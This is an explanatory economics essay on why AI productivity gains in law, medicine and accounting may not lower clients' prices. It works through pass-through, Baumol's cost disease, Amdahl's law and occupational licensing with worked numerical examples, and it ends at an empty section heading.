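# Why AI productivity gains may not lower prices in law, medicine and accounting

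## What has to happen before faster professional work becomes cheaper?

Law, medicine and accounting are licensed professions, so only people approved by a public or professional body may practise them, and most clients cannot do the work themselves. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, many professionals have used generative AI to draft contracts, write up medical visits and sort tax records, which it often does much faster than they can. Whether their clients then pay less depends on who else may sell the service, who is responsible for mistakes, which tasks are sold together at one price, and how the client pays.

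Each US state licenses its own lawyers, physicians and certified public accountants. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, single out two sets of rules in law. Unauthorized practice rules make it illegal, and in some states a felony, for anyone without a licence to apply legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances. Most states also limit who may share in legal fees, which in effect keeps outside investors from owning law firms. Medical licensing reserves surgery and most diagnosis and prescribing for approved clinicians. Accounting is more open, since a business can hire anyone to keep its books, but it needs a certified public accountant to sign an audit opinion, the formal judgement on whether its accounts are fair. Britain regulates some of this work more loosely, and in England and Wales, for example, people who are not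 lawyers can own law firms.

### From the desk to the bill

Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour for a piece of work that takes ten hours, so the client pays $4,000. If AI cuts the ten hours to five, four things must happen before the client is better off. The work must take less time even after checking and correcting are included. The firm's cost must fall. The firm must then lower its price. And the client must still get the result they wanted at that lower price.

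Productivity is the amount a worker produces per hour, and in this example it has doubled. Cost is what the firm spends to supply the service, mainly on salaries, offices, insurance and software. Price is what the buyer pays. Pass-through is the share of a change in the seller's cost that shows up in the price. If a firm's cost falls by $1,000 and its price falls by $300, pass-through is 30%.

The firm keeps the other $700, and some of that may be what economists call rent, which is income above what it would take to keep a person or firm supplying the service. A surgeon who earns $500,000 a year but would go on operating for $300,000 has a rent of $200,000. Established firms and professionals can keep such income for as long as competitors cannot enter the market and undercut them, so pass-through depends heavily on competition.

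### How much time AI saves

Researchers usually report AI's effect as a productivity gain, which is a larger percentage than the time saved. A worker who produces 25% more per hour spends 20% less time on each piece of work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, puts the usual gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. If those are gains in output per hour, they mean roughly 17–38% less time per task in controlled studies and 13–23% less in workplaces. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) pooled the early studies and found an average gain of 17%.

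So the halving in the ten-hour example is a larger time saving than these studies typically found, though it has precedents. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Imas, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. In an early experiment, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a set task in 56% less time.

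AI can also slow work down. In 2025 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, timed 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks, and they took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them 20% faster. By February 2026 METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before. It could not measure by how much, partly because a growing number of developers declined to join a study that required them to do some work without AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts the size of these figures, and its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The increase itself is easier to trust, since most of the published experiments used models that are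 now well behind the best.

Part of the disagreement is over whether to count the time spent checking and correcting AI's work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts it because it looks good and finishes in six, with both errors still in. OpenAI announced in 2025 that AI could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test of AI on professional work, about 100 times faster than experts. Its research paper added the time an expert needs to review each output and redo the failures, and put the speedup from GPT-5 at 1.12 to 1.39 times. Newer models fail less often, but experts still have to review their output. Lijo calculates that review time alone would have capped GPT-5's speedup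 at 3.6 times under GDPval's procedure.

Across a whole workforce the savings look much smaller. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) ask a representative sample of employed Americans every quarter how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. The reported savings amounted to 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter they were 3.5% in legal occupations, a small group whose figure has fluctuated between 0.4% and 6.2%. They were 1.8% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 2.9% in business and financial operations, which includes accountants.

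These low numbers are compatible with the experiments, because AI can save a good deal of time where people use it and still save little overall if they don't use it in most of their working hours. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but they used it in only 6.3% of all work hours. If people worked with AI for 6.3 hours in every hundred and saved 2.2, the same work would have taken them 8.5 hours without it, a saving of about a quarter. A small share of workers also accounts for most of the time saved. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of 38,375 American adults in summer 2026, found that the 9% of workers who report saving eight or more hours a week account for over half of all the hours saved.

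### When saved time lowers the firm's cost

A firm that pays its lawyers annual salaries does not spend less when one of them finishes early. Its cost per matter falls only if the same people handle more matters or fewer people handle the same number. Often neither happens. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, concludes that workers take most of the saved time as leisure on the job or spend it on tasks that AI does not affect. One of its sources is *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. AI users in the survey cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but about half saved almost no time, and those who did save time did not produce more on average.

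Danish payroll records support the same conclusion. Imas reports that Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official data on pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out an effect of more than 2% on either. The evidence runs only to the end of 2024, before AI could carry out long tasks by itself, so it should not be read as a forecast.

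The savings also depend on how much of a professional's day the tool affects. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Clio, which makes software for law firms, of forty thousand customers. In an eight-hour day, the average lawyer did 2.3 hours of billable work, billed 1.9 hours and collected payment for 1.6. The rest of the day went to finding clients, administration and pursuing payment. Halving the time spent on billable work would free a little over an hour a day per lawyer, but it would not reduce the cost of the office or insurance. AI that took over administration might reduce costs more than AI that drafts documents.

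### Four ways of paying

Suppose that the firm's cost does fall. What happens to the bill depends first on how the client pays.

Under hourly billing, which corporate law firms in the United States largely use, faster work lowers the client's bill if the rate stays the same. Under a fixed fee, which is common for wills, tax returns and audits, the firm keeps any savings until someone renegotiates the fee.

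Doctors are mostly paid from a fee schedule, a list of prices that a public or private insurer sets. Medicare, the American public insurer for people over 65, pays a listed amount for each kind of visit or procedure. A doctor who finishes her notes in half the time gets the same payment until the insurer revises the list. In Britain, the National Health Service pays for most care out of taxes, and patients get no bill for seeing a doctor. The last method is a contingency fee, a share of the result. American injury lawyers often take about a third of what the client recovers. A lawyer who takes a third of a $60,000 settlement gets $20,000, whether the case took a hundred hours or fifty.

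### The ten-hour matter under four bills

The figures below compare hourly and fixed pricing for the ten-hour matter. Assuming each hour costs the firm $250, the matter cost $2,500 before AI and left a profit of $1,500. With AI it costs $1,300, which is five hours at $250 plus $50 for the software.

| Arrangement | Client's bill | Firm's cost | Left for the firm | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
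| Before AI: ten hours at $400 | $4,000 | $2,500 | $1,500 | – |
| Five hours, same rate of $400 | $2,000 | $1,300 | $700 | 167% |
| Five hours, rate doubled to $800 | $4,000 | $1,300 | $2,700 | 0% |
| Fixed fee of $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,300 | $2,700 | 0% |
| Fixed fee after a rival offers $3,100 and the firm matches it | $3,100 | $1,300 | $1,800 | 75% |

If the hourly rate stays the same, the client saves $2,000 but the firm's cost falls by only $1,200, so its margin drops by more than half. A firm with clients waiting can accept this, because it can sell the five freed hours on another five-hour matter and earn a combined margin of $1,400, nearly what it earned before. A firm without clients waiting has a strong incentive to raise its rate.

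The firm can also spend the saved hours on the same matter, doing more research and another round of drafting. The client then pays $4,000 for more thorough work and saves nothing, although the firm hasn't raised its prices. Curl and colleagues point out that lawyers' pay and promotion depend on hours billed, which pushes firms to do this.

The client pays the same under the doubled rate and the fixed fee, but may well prefer the fixed fee because it is predictable. Richard Tromans, founder of the trade site Artificial Lawyer, argued there in July 2026 that a fixed fee need not be competitive. His article, *Should Clients Expect Price Cuts Due To Legal AI?*, compares elite law firms to makers of luxury handbags, whose customers do not expect discounts. Newer firms built around AI do offer lower prices, but they need clients who will not happily pay five times as much for a more prestigious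 firm.

Such clients are more reasonable than they sound. Legal work is what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even afterwards. Clients therefore rely on reputation, and a low price may worry them. The outcome in the bottom row of the table depends on a rival whom the client trusts, and the rules on licences and ownership limit the number of such rivals.

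In that row the client gains $900, the firm's owners $300 and the AI vendor $50. The vendor could gain more by charging more for its software. Staff gain if they get a share of the profit as higher pay or work shorter hours, and they lose if the firm decides it needs fewer of them. In medicine, an insurer stands between the buyer and the seller. When the insurer cuts a listed price, it receives the savings first, and patients benefit only through lower charges at the clinic or lower premiums.

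### The same result for less

Even if a document costs less, the client still needs the result it is meant to help achieve. Curl and colleagues distinguish inputs (the hours and tools used in the work), outputs (the contracts, motions and briefs it produces) and outcomes (such as a settled dispute or a protected right). In medicine, the outputs would include notes and test reports, and the outcome is the patient's health.

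AI can improve the output of a service without improving the outcome for the customer. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Agents with an AI assistant answered faster and got better ratings, but customers came back with unsolved problems about as often as before.

Lawsuits add another difficulty because each side has to outdo the other. If AI lets both sides file twice as many motions for the same money, each may end up paying as much as before for the same chance of winning, and the judge still has to read everything. Curl and colleagues expect this most in litigation and, to a lesser degree, in negotiated contracts. They exclude work without an opponent, such as estate planning, where a cheaper document can mean a cheaper result.

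## Why do services get dearer as other industries become more productive?

A firm's costs can rise even when its own work has not changed, because it competes with other employers for the same workers. The Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen developed this argument in the 1960s while trying to explain why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. It applies to any service that takes about as much of a person's time as it did a generation ago, and it does not require anyone to be greedy or inefficient.

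Baumol and Bowen's best-known example is a string quartet. In a passage that New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes, they point out that a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes about three hours of labour from its four players, and that nobody has found a way to perform it live with much less. Car makers, by contrast, have found many ways to build a car with less labour. If car workers' pay rises with their output, musicians' pay must rise too, or fewer people will become musicians. Car makers can cover the higher wages by selling more cars per worker, but a quartet cannot play more Schubert per hour, so pay rises in the arts "are directly translated into higher costs" (Baumol and Bowen, 1966, *Performing Arts*).

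Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok later calculated figures for the example, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes them. Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 takes 2.66 hours of labour to perform. That labour was worth $3.02 at the average wage of 1826 ($1.14 an hour) and $70.33 at the average wage of 2010 ($26.44 an hour), or 23 times as much. Yet in both years a worker on the average wage had to work 2.66 hours to pay for the musicians' time. The quartet became dearer only relative to other things, which people had learned to make with far less work. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease. When a service's productivity grows more slowly than the rest of the economy's, its wages must still keep up, so its price rises relative to the prices of other things.

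### From wages to prices

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned the argument into a model with two sectors. Labour is the only cost, and an hour of it earns the same wage, W, in both. In an hour a worker can produce G units of goods or S units of services. A unit of goods therefore costs W/G to make and a unit of services W/S. If firms compete, prices settle at cost, since a firm that charges more loses its customers to one that does not. The relative price of the service is then

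(W/S) ÷ (W/G) = G/S.

The wage cancels out, leaving only the ratio of the two productivities. If G grows by 2% a year and S does not grow, the service's relative price rises by 2% a year, regardless of inflation or wage bargaining.

Suppose a worker can make ten shirts or prepare one tax return in an hour. A return then costs as much as ten shirts. When better machines raise output to twenty shirts an hour, a return must cost as much as twenty. An accountant who still charged ten would earn half as much as a shirt maker and would do better to switch. The price rises even though nobody has a monopoly or earns a rent. Any profit that firms keep because the rules limit entry adds to the price.

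Baumol did not think his simplifications mattered much. Pay does not have to be equal in the two sectors, so long as it rises and falls together in the long run. If surgeons always earned ten times a factory worker's wage, the relative price of surgery would still follow G/S. He did consider it essential that some activities allow productivity to grow year after year while others allow only "sporadic" increases. He thought this depended on the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of work went into it. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product, and parents judge a school partly by how many pupils each teacher has.

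Professional work contains both kinds. A company that needs a contract doesn't care how long it took to draft, much as someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how long it took to make. A patient who wants a doctor to listen, or a defendant who wants somebody beside him in court, is buying something closer to a quartet's performance, where the labour is part of the product.

### Tests across industries

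Evidence has largely supported the price prediction. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus examined American industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant ones clearly had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Overall productivity growth also slowed as their share of the economy grew. In a 2019 book for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, Helland and Tabarrok tested the effect in many more industries. One chapter covers sectors where the effect fails to explain why prices rose.

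Some of the pattern may come from how statisticians measure price and productivity. They usually estimate the real output of a service by dividing spending on it by a price index, which tracks the price of a fixed service over time. If the index misses an improvement in quality, they will overstate the rise in price and understate productivity to the same extent. Price and productivity will then seem to move in opposite directions even if nothing else connects them.

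After Baumol died in 2017, the University of Chicago's business school asked a panel of American economists whether rising productivity in manufacturing makes labour-intensive services cost more. According to Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease*, 59% agreed, or 88% when answers were weighted by confidence. David Cutler, a health economist at Harvard, was among the dissenters. He answered that the claim holds for sectors without technological change, and that health care has a lot of it. Nordhaus also disagreed, because he thought progress in manufacturing could raise or lower costs elsewhere, depending on the demand for labour. His objection is consistent with his own study's finding that industries with lagging productivity become relatively dearer.

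### Has law stood still?

Cutler's doubt about medicine applies to law as well. Michael Abramowicz, a law professor at George Washington University, calls the logic of the cost disease "practically tautological" in *Legal Productivity, the Cost Disease, and AI*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. But people can dispute whether a particular industry has stagnated. He examines law in *The Cost of Justice at the Dawn of AI* (Abramowicz, 2024), a draft later published in the Florida State University Law Review as *Law's Cost Disease*. The few earlier writers on the question had all concluded that law has the disease. Abramowicz tends to agree, but he thinks this is harder to prove than they supposed.

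Most of them relied on price indices. Between January 2001 and 2023, the price of legal services to American consumers rose 22% more than consumer prices in general, or roughly 0.9% a year. An index of the prices charged by producers of legal services rose 45% more than consumer prices between 1997 and 2021, or roughly 1.5% a year. Court records point weakly in the same direction. The number of American lawyers grew by 30% between 2000 and 2022, while civil filings rose slightly in federal courts and fell in state courts over the shorter period for which Abramowicz has figures.

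He puts more weight on the disappearance of trials. In 1962, 12% of the civil cases that American federal courts closed had gone to trial, and by 2017 about 1% had. In the usual economic account of settlement, more cases settle as legal work gets more expensive, because both sides together save more by avoiding a trial. Suppose a plaintiff expects a court to award her $100,000 and the defendant expects to lose only $60,000. No settlement would suit both if a trial would cost them $30,000 in total, but both could gain by settling if it would cost them $50,000. Baumol expected that any stagnant service buyers can do without would similarly shrink and perhaps survive as a luxury.

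The legal historian John Langbein has another explanation for the decline of trials. He credits changes in federal procedure that let each side see the other's evidence early and so narrow their disagreement about what the case is worth. Marc Galanter, a legal scholar who has studied the decline, asks why this effect should still be growing after almost eighty years, and why car accident cases, in which the two sides usually share their information, go to trial more often than any other type.

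The main argument that legal productivity has kept up is that price indices miss improvements in the work. When a luggage maker replaces vinyl trim with leather, American statisticians can estimate the leather's value and subtract it from the price increase. Legal work gives them little to measure, and one side's success in a lawsuit is the other's failure. Eurostat and the OECD concede in a guide for national statisticians that "quality changes in the legal sector can hardly be revealed". Lawyers now have searchable databases and software that sorts through an opponent's documents, so an hour of their time probably achieves more than it did in 1990. Each year's court decisions also settle more legal questions, which may let lawyers resolve disputes faster or may give them more to argue about. Even the decline in trials could be an improvement if settlements reach the same result for less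 money.

Still, to close the gap between the two price series, unrecorded improvements would need to have made a given amount of legal work 22% to 45% more valuable in a little over two decades, beyond any improvements that the indices also missed in other goods. That is easy to believe for research and document review, but much less so for court appearances, negotiation and client meetings. Abramowicz suspects that law has lagged behind industries such as agriculture and information technology.

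### One gain against a steady drift

AI might raise professional productivity substantially and still leave prices, some years later, about where they started. Suppose productivity in the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year, about the rate Baumol and Bowen gave for the United States over the half-century before they wrote. Professional productivity has been flat, but AI then raises it once by 25%, towards the top of the 15–30% range found in most workplace experiments. The relative price of professional services falls by 20%, from 100 to 100/1.25 = 80. It then rises by 2% a year again and returns to 100 in a little over 11 years, because 1.02^11.3 ≈ 1.25.

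| Years after the gain | Relative price with AI | Relative price without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 88 | 110 |
| 10 | 98 | 122 |
| 11 | 99 | 124 |
| 12 | 101 | 127 |
| 20 | 119 | 149 |

After 11 years, the service is still 20% cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but its price is no lower than it was before AI. How long the price takes to return to 100 depends on the drift. It takes about 15 years at the faster rate in the American legal price series and about 25 at the slower rate. If AI also lifts growth in the rest of the economy to 3% a year, it takes seven and a half years.

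Baumol classed retailing as stagnant even though self-service, supermarkets and ready-wrapped goods had each raised the output of shop staff, because he did not expect such improvements to keep coming indefinitely. Whether AI is another such improvement or the start of continuous productivity growth depends largely on how much of the work it can eventually do.

### The hours that AI leaves alone

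If a legal matter needs 100 hours and AI makes 40 of them three times faster, those 40 hours become 13.3 and the other 60 are unchanged. The total is 73.3 hours, a saving of 27%. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the hours by a factor of k, the fraction of the original time that remains is (1 − s) + s/k. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However large k is, that fraction cannot fall below 1 − s, so the saving in this example cannot exceed 40%.

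| Speed of AI on its 40 hours | Total hours | Time saved | Share of total that AI does not touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times faster | 73.3 | 27% | 82% |
| 10 times faster | 64.0 | 36% | 94% |
| 100 times faster | 60.4 | 40% | 99% |
| Instant | 60.0 | 40% | 100% |

Increasing AI's speedup from three times to ten times saves nine more hours, and increasing it from ten to a hundred saves fewer than four. By then nearly all the cost comes from the 60 hours that people still work, and those hours get dearer every year as wages rise with productivity elsewhere. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the savings would offset only about 26 years of cost increases at 2% a year.

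Abramowicz expects AI to help lawyers more with research, drafting and exchanging documents than with anything they do in person. In England, solicitors traditionally prepare cases and barristers argue them in court. If AI halved the solicitors' hours, the bill would fall, but the barrister's fee would make up a larger share of it.

The 40% in the example is an assumption, and that share can grow. An AI system that learns to conduct client interviews or run a whole audit test reduces the hours of work that AI doesn't touch, which may lower the price more than speeding up work it already does. Once AI does its own part almost instantly, the human hours in each matter would have to shrink by about 2% every year to hold the relative price steady against 2% productivity growth elsewhere.

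### When AI spreads through every industry

The rest of the economy uses AI too, so the professions' productivity gains have to be compared with everyone else's. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model this for EU countries, where taxes pay for most health care and education. Their model has two sectors, public services and the private market, and production in each consists of many tasks. Machines and software can do some of these tasks more cheaply than people, and AI increases how many they can do.

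In this model, the relative cost of services can rise even when AI takes over the same number of tasks in the market and public sectors, provided services start out more labour-intensive than the rest of the economy. When firms in the market sector automate a task, their costs fall, and they compete for workers until higher wages have used up the saving. The public sector must pay those higher wages too, and because people do more of its tasks, the rise costs it more than its own automation saves.

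More generally, the paper's equations imply that the relative cost of services rises if the share of tasks done by people falls by a smaller proportion in services than elsewhere. Say people do 80% of the tasks in services and 60% in the rest of the economy. If AI takes over five percentage points of the tasks in each, the human shares fall to 75% and 55%. That is a drop of about 6% in services and 8% in the rest of the economy, so services become relatively dearer. If AI takes over eight points in services and six elsewhere, both shares fall by a tenth and the relative cost stays the same. If it takes over twelve points in services and six elsewhere, services become relatively cheaper.

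In the benchmark scenario, automation advances by 5 percentage points in the market sector and 2.5 in public services, and EU output grows by 12%. Government deficits widen by nearly 1% of GDP, but the Baumol effect accounts for less than a tenth of that. Most of the increase comes from income moving from wages to capital, which European governments tax less. In the model, then, the Baumol effect has only a small effect on public budgets, at least for automation on this scale.

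Two of the main model's assumptions matter for the professions. First, it assumes that investors supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged price, which is why wages rise. If the stock of capital is fixed, wages fall instead, and the effects in the benchmark scenario are smaller but keep the same direction. Second, it assumes that AI replaces workers on particular tasks. Bastani and colleagues also model AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them, which is closer to how most doctors and lawyers have used it so far. In that case, pressure on public budgets rises if the private sector gains proportionally more than public services, and falls if public services gain more.

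### If the professions improve faster

Under the formula G/S, relative prices can fall as well as rise. If AI raised productivity in law by 5% a year and productivity elsewhere grew by 3%, the relative price of legal work would fall by almost 2% a year, or about 18% over a decade. Abramowicz discusses this possibility in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will AI Make Law Productive?* and thinks it will probably happen, though perhaps not within ten years. Several of the weaknesses of 2023 models that he listed as counterarguments, such as dull prose and an inability to take in a whole case file, have eased since.

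Law could well gain more than most industries, because so much of it consists of reading and writing. A 2023 study by Edward Felten and colleagues ranked legal services as the industry most exposed to advances in language models. Construction, farming and transport depend more on robots, which could bring them larger gains later. The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming gives some early support. Workers in law and in business and finance reported saving a larger share of their hours than the average American worker, and healthcare practitioners a slightly smaller one. Swedish research that Bastani and colleagues cite also finds that AI has less to offer welfare services than other sectors, though the difference shrank between 2013 and 2022.

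The differences between the professions are small, and the legal figure is unsteady, but they are enough to rule out treating all three like string quartets just because they are services. If law and accounting do keep their lead, the model predicts that their prices will fall, but this depends on the assumption that a rival will undercut any firm that keeps its old price.

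## How do licensing and limits on entry decide who keeps a cost saving?

In law, medicine and auditing, a rival who wants to undercut established firms must first hold a licence, then persuade clients that a lower price does not mean worse work.

### Buyers who cannot judge the work

Legal work is a credence good, meaning that buyers may be unable to judge its quality even after they receive it. A client who wins a lawsuit may never know whether she won because of her lawyer or in spite of him. Curl and colleagues note that even other lawyers struggle to grade legal work, because the result reflects many small decisions. Patients have a similar difficulty judging their care, as do investors who rely on an audit, since a careless audit of an honest company looks just like a careful one.

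The economist Kenneth Arrow applied this reasoning to medicine in 1963, and it remains the traditional case for licensing. If buyers cannot tell good practitioners from bad, the state can at least keep out untrained people. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026), a review of the American market for doctors, mentions two other remedies that would exclude fewer people. One is to publish the results patients can expect from each provider, and the other is to make providers pay for poor work, as American malpractice law already does.

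A licence sets a minimum standard but does little to help a client choose among the people who meet it. Clients judge quality by signs such as the prestige of a lawyer's law school, and a discount can put them off. Suppose a firm handles 100 matters a year at $4,000 each, and each costs it $2,500, as in the ten-hour example before AI. If it cuts its price by $300, it needs 25 more matters to earn the same profit. Once AI has brought the cost down to $1,300, it needs only 13 more. The saving makes a price cut more attractive, but if clients distrust discounts and the cut brings in only five more matters, the firm earns more by leaving its price alone.

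### How many people may enter

Some people support occupational licensing because they want to prevent harm, and others because they already have a licence and would like fewer competitors. In Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026), the economist Timothy Taylor compares these two groups to the Baptists and bootleggers who both wanted American alcohol bans, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business.

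American medicine has some of the tightest limits on entry. In 1981 a report requested by Congress predicted a surplus of 145,000 doctors by 2000 and recommended restricting enrolment. Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools, and the number of graduates hardly changed until the mid-2000s. According to Gottlieb and Nicholson, first-year places at schools that award the standard medical degree grew by 34% between 1980 and 2025, while the population grew by 50% and the population over 64 by 140%. These schools now have 2.3 applicants for every place. The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

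Graduates then need a residency, which is a paid training post in a hospital. A hospital that wants to add posts must get permission from a committee made up mainly of doctors. These committees also control entry to the best-paid specialties. Orthopaedic surgeons earned an average of $680,000 in 2024, compared with $265,000 to $326,000 in the three primary care specialties. More than a fifth of American graduates who applied only in dermatology, orthopaedic surgery or plastic surgery that year did not get a post.

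High pay alone does not prove that doctors earn rents, since they train for many years and work long hours. Gottlieb and Nicholson report that, after adjusting for both, primary care doctors earn slightly less than lawyers over a lifetime, and other doctors earn substantially more. So specialists probably earn rents and primary care doctors may not, although law is an imperfect comparison because it also has entry barriers. Law and accounting have no national cap on training places like the one in specialist medicine. People who complete the required education and pass the exams can generally enter either profession, so supply can grow, though it takes years.

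### The pass-through formula

Economists worked out how buyers and sellers share a change in cost by studying taxes. A tax on each unit sold raises the seller's cost, and a technology that saves money on each unit works like a tax cut. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, set out the result for a competitive market, in which no seller is large enough to influence the price:

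pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + demand elasticity/supply elasticity).

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer. Buyers get 80% of a cost saving if supply is four times as elastic as demand, half if the two are equally elastic, and 20% if supply is a quarter as elastic as demand.

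If supply cannot grow at all, its elasticity is zero and buyers get none of the cost saving. Even if sellers compete, the quantity for sale and the demand for it are unchanged, so the price that balances them stays the same. A seller who charged less would have more customers than she could serve.

A monopolist that can expand will usually cut its price when its costs fall, even though it has no rivals, because each extra sale has become more profitable and it needs a lower price to win one. Under Weyl and Fabinger's formula for monopoly, the price falls by half of the saving per unit when demand is a straight line and each unit costs the same to produce.

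Suppose one firm sells all the legal work in a town and can hire as many lawyers as it wants. If it charges P dollars per matter, it sells Q matters a year, where P = 6,000 − 0.2Q. Its most profitable price is halfway between its cost per matter and $6,000, the price at which nobody buys. If the cost is $1,000, it charges $3,500 and sells 12,500 matters. If AI lowers the cost to $600, it charges $3,300 and sells 13,500, so clients get $200 of the $400 saving per matter.

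However, the firm gains little from cutting its price. Its profit after the saving would be $36.25 million at the old price and $36.45 million at the new one, a difference of about half a percent. A monopolist that worried even slightly about looking cheap might keep the old price.

The result that a monopolist passes on half of a cost saving assumes straight-line demand. If demand instead has a constant elasticity of 3, the monopolist lowers its price by 150% of the saving. Competition usually brings pass-through closer to 100%. In a standard model with straight-line demand, where a few rivals each choose how much to sell and all get the same saving, two firms pass on two thirds of it and nine firms pass on 90%.

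All these results assume that every firm's costs fall. RBB Economics' *Cost Pass Through Report*, written for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, stresses that a change in one firm's costs has different effects from an industry-wide change. A firm that adopts AI before its competitors can charge the going rate and keep most of the saving. Pass-through also depends on the kind of cost. *If you don't know, you can pass*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, lists a change in variable costs, which rise with each extra unit of work, among the conditions for high pass-through. A law firm that saves on office rent has less reason to change its prices than one that spends less on each matter.

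### A market with 100,000 licensed hours

In a licensed profession, the supply of licensed time may matter more than the number of firms. Suppose many competing lawyers can together work 100,000 hours a year, and each matter takes ten of those hours plus $500 of support from paralegals and other staff who need no licence. The lawyers can handle 10,000 matters a year. If clients have the same demand as in the monopoly example, the price per matter is 6,000 − 0.2 × 10,000 = $4,000. After support costs, the lawyers keep $3,500 per matter, or $350 an hour.

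Now AI takes over most of the support work and cuts its cost to $100 per matter. Each matter still takes ten licensed hours, so the lawyers can still handle only 10,000 matters and the price stays at $4,000. They keep the whole $400 saving, and their income rises to $390 an hour. If they work for firms, the firms will compete to hire them until most of the gain has gone into salaries.

If AI instead reduces the licensed time per matter to eight hours, the same lawyers can handle 12,500 matters. To find clients for the extra 2,500, they have to lower the price to $3,500.

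| Change | Licensed hours per matter | Support cost | Matters a year | Price | Lawyers' income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | $500 | 10,000 | $4,000 | $350 |
| AI cuts support cost only | 10 | $100 | 10,000 | $4,000 | $390 |
| AI cuts licensed hours only | 8 | $500 | 12,500 | $3,500 | $375 |
| AI cuts both | 8 | $100 | 12,500 | $3,500 | $425 |
| Hours drift back to ten | 10 | $100 | 10,000 | $4,000 | $390 |
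| AI halves licensed hours only | 5 | $500 | 20,000 | $2,000 | $300 |

In the last two rows, lawyers' interests differ from clients'. If lawyers use the two saved hours for another round of research, the market goes back to 10,000 matters and the price to $4,000. Lawyers and clients both gain when AI saves two hours, but lawyers lose if it saves five, because they must then halve the price to find enough clients. A profession in that position would have good reason to welcome new standards that require more work on each matter.

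The example exaggerates how rigid supply is. Some lawyers would work longer for higher pay, and more people would join the profession. If a 1% higher price increased the amount of work supplied by 0.5%, the supply elasticity would be 0.5. The demand equation implies a demand elasticity of 2 at $4,000, so the formula would give a pass-through of 20%, and clients would get $80 of the $400 saved on support. Their share would grow as more people qualified.

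In American medicine, insurers' fee schedules fix many prices, so extra capacity may shorten waiting times before it affects any bill. Gottlieb and Nicholson cite a 2025 survey of 15 large cities in which patients waited an average of 31 days for an appointment.

Whether AI lowers prices also depends partly on whether it saves support costs or licensed time. Software that replaces a paralegal or a medical secretary saves money, but the professional may keep all of it. A tool that shortens the lawyer's own part of the work lets her take on another client, which could lower prices.

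### What licensing does to pay

The model implies that professions with restricted entry should earn more and charge more. Pay is easier to study than prices because researchers can ask workers in surveys whether they need a licence. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Kleiner and Krueger (2011) used a national survey designed for this purpose and found that licensing was associated with about 18% higher wages in the United States. A 2009 version of the paper put the figure at 14%. Government certification, which lets workers advertise that they have met a standard but doesn't stop others from doing the job, was associated with a much smaller gain. This is consistent with licensed workers earning more partly because customers cannot choose someone without a licence.

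The newest estimates are similar. In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) gathered surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6–19% more than comparable unlicensed workers, depending on the method. They estimate that Britain, France and Sweden license a smaller share of workers than the United States does, while Germany and Japan license a larger share.

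Brookings (2018), a Washington think tank, notes that part of the wage premium for licensed workers repays them for the cost of training and the wages they gave up to do it, so not all of the premium is rent. Statisticians can adjust for schooling and experience, but they may miss other ways in which licensed workers differ from unlicensed ones. Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, in *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing*, leave open whether licensed workers earn more because they have used political influence to restrict supply or because customers value their reputation.

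Researchers can also learn little about lawyers or doctors in particular from these averages. Every American state licenses both, so there are no unlicensed lawyers or doctors to compare them with. But researchers can study states that let less expensive professionals do some of the same work.

### What licensing does to prices

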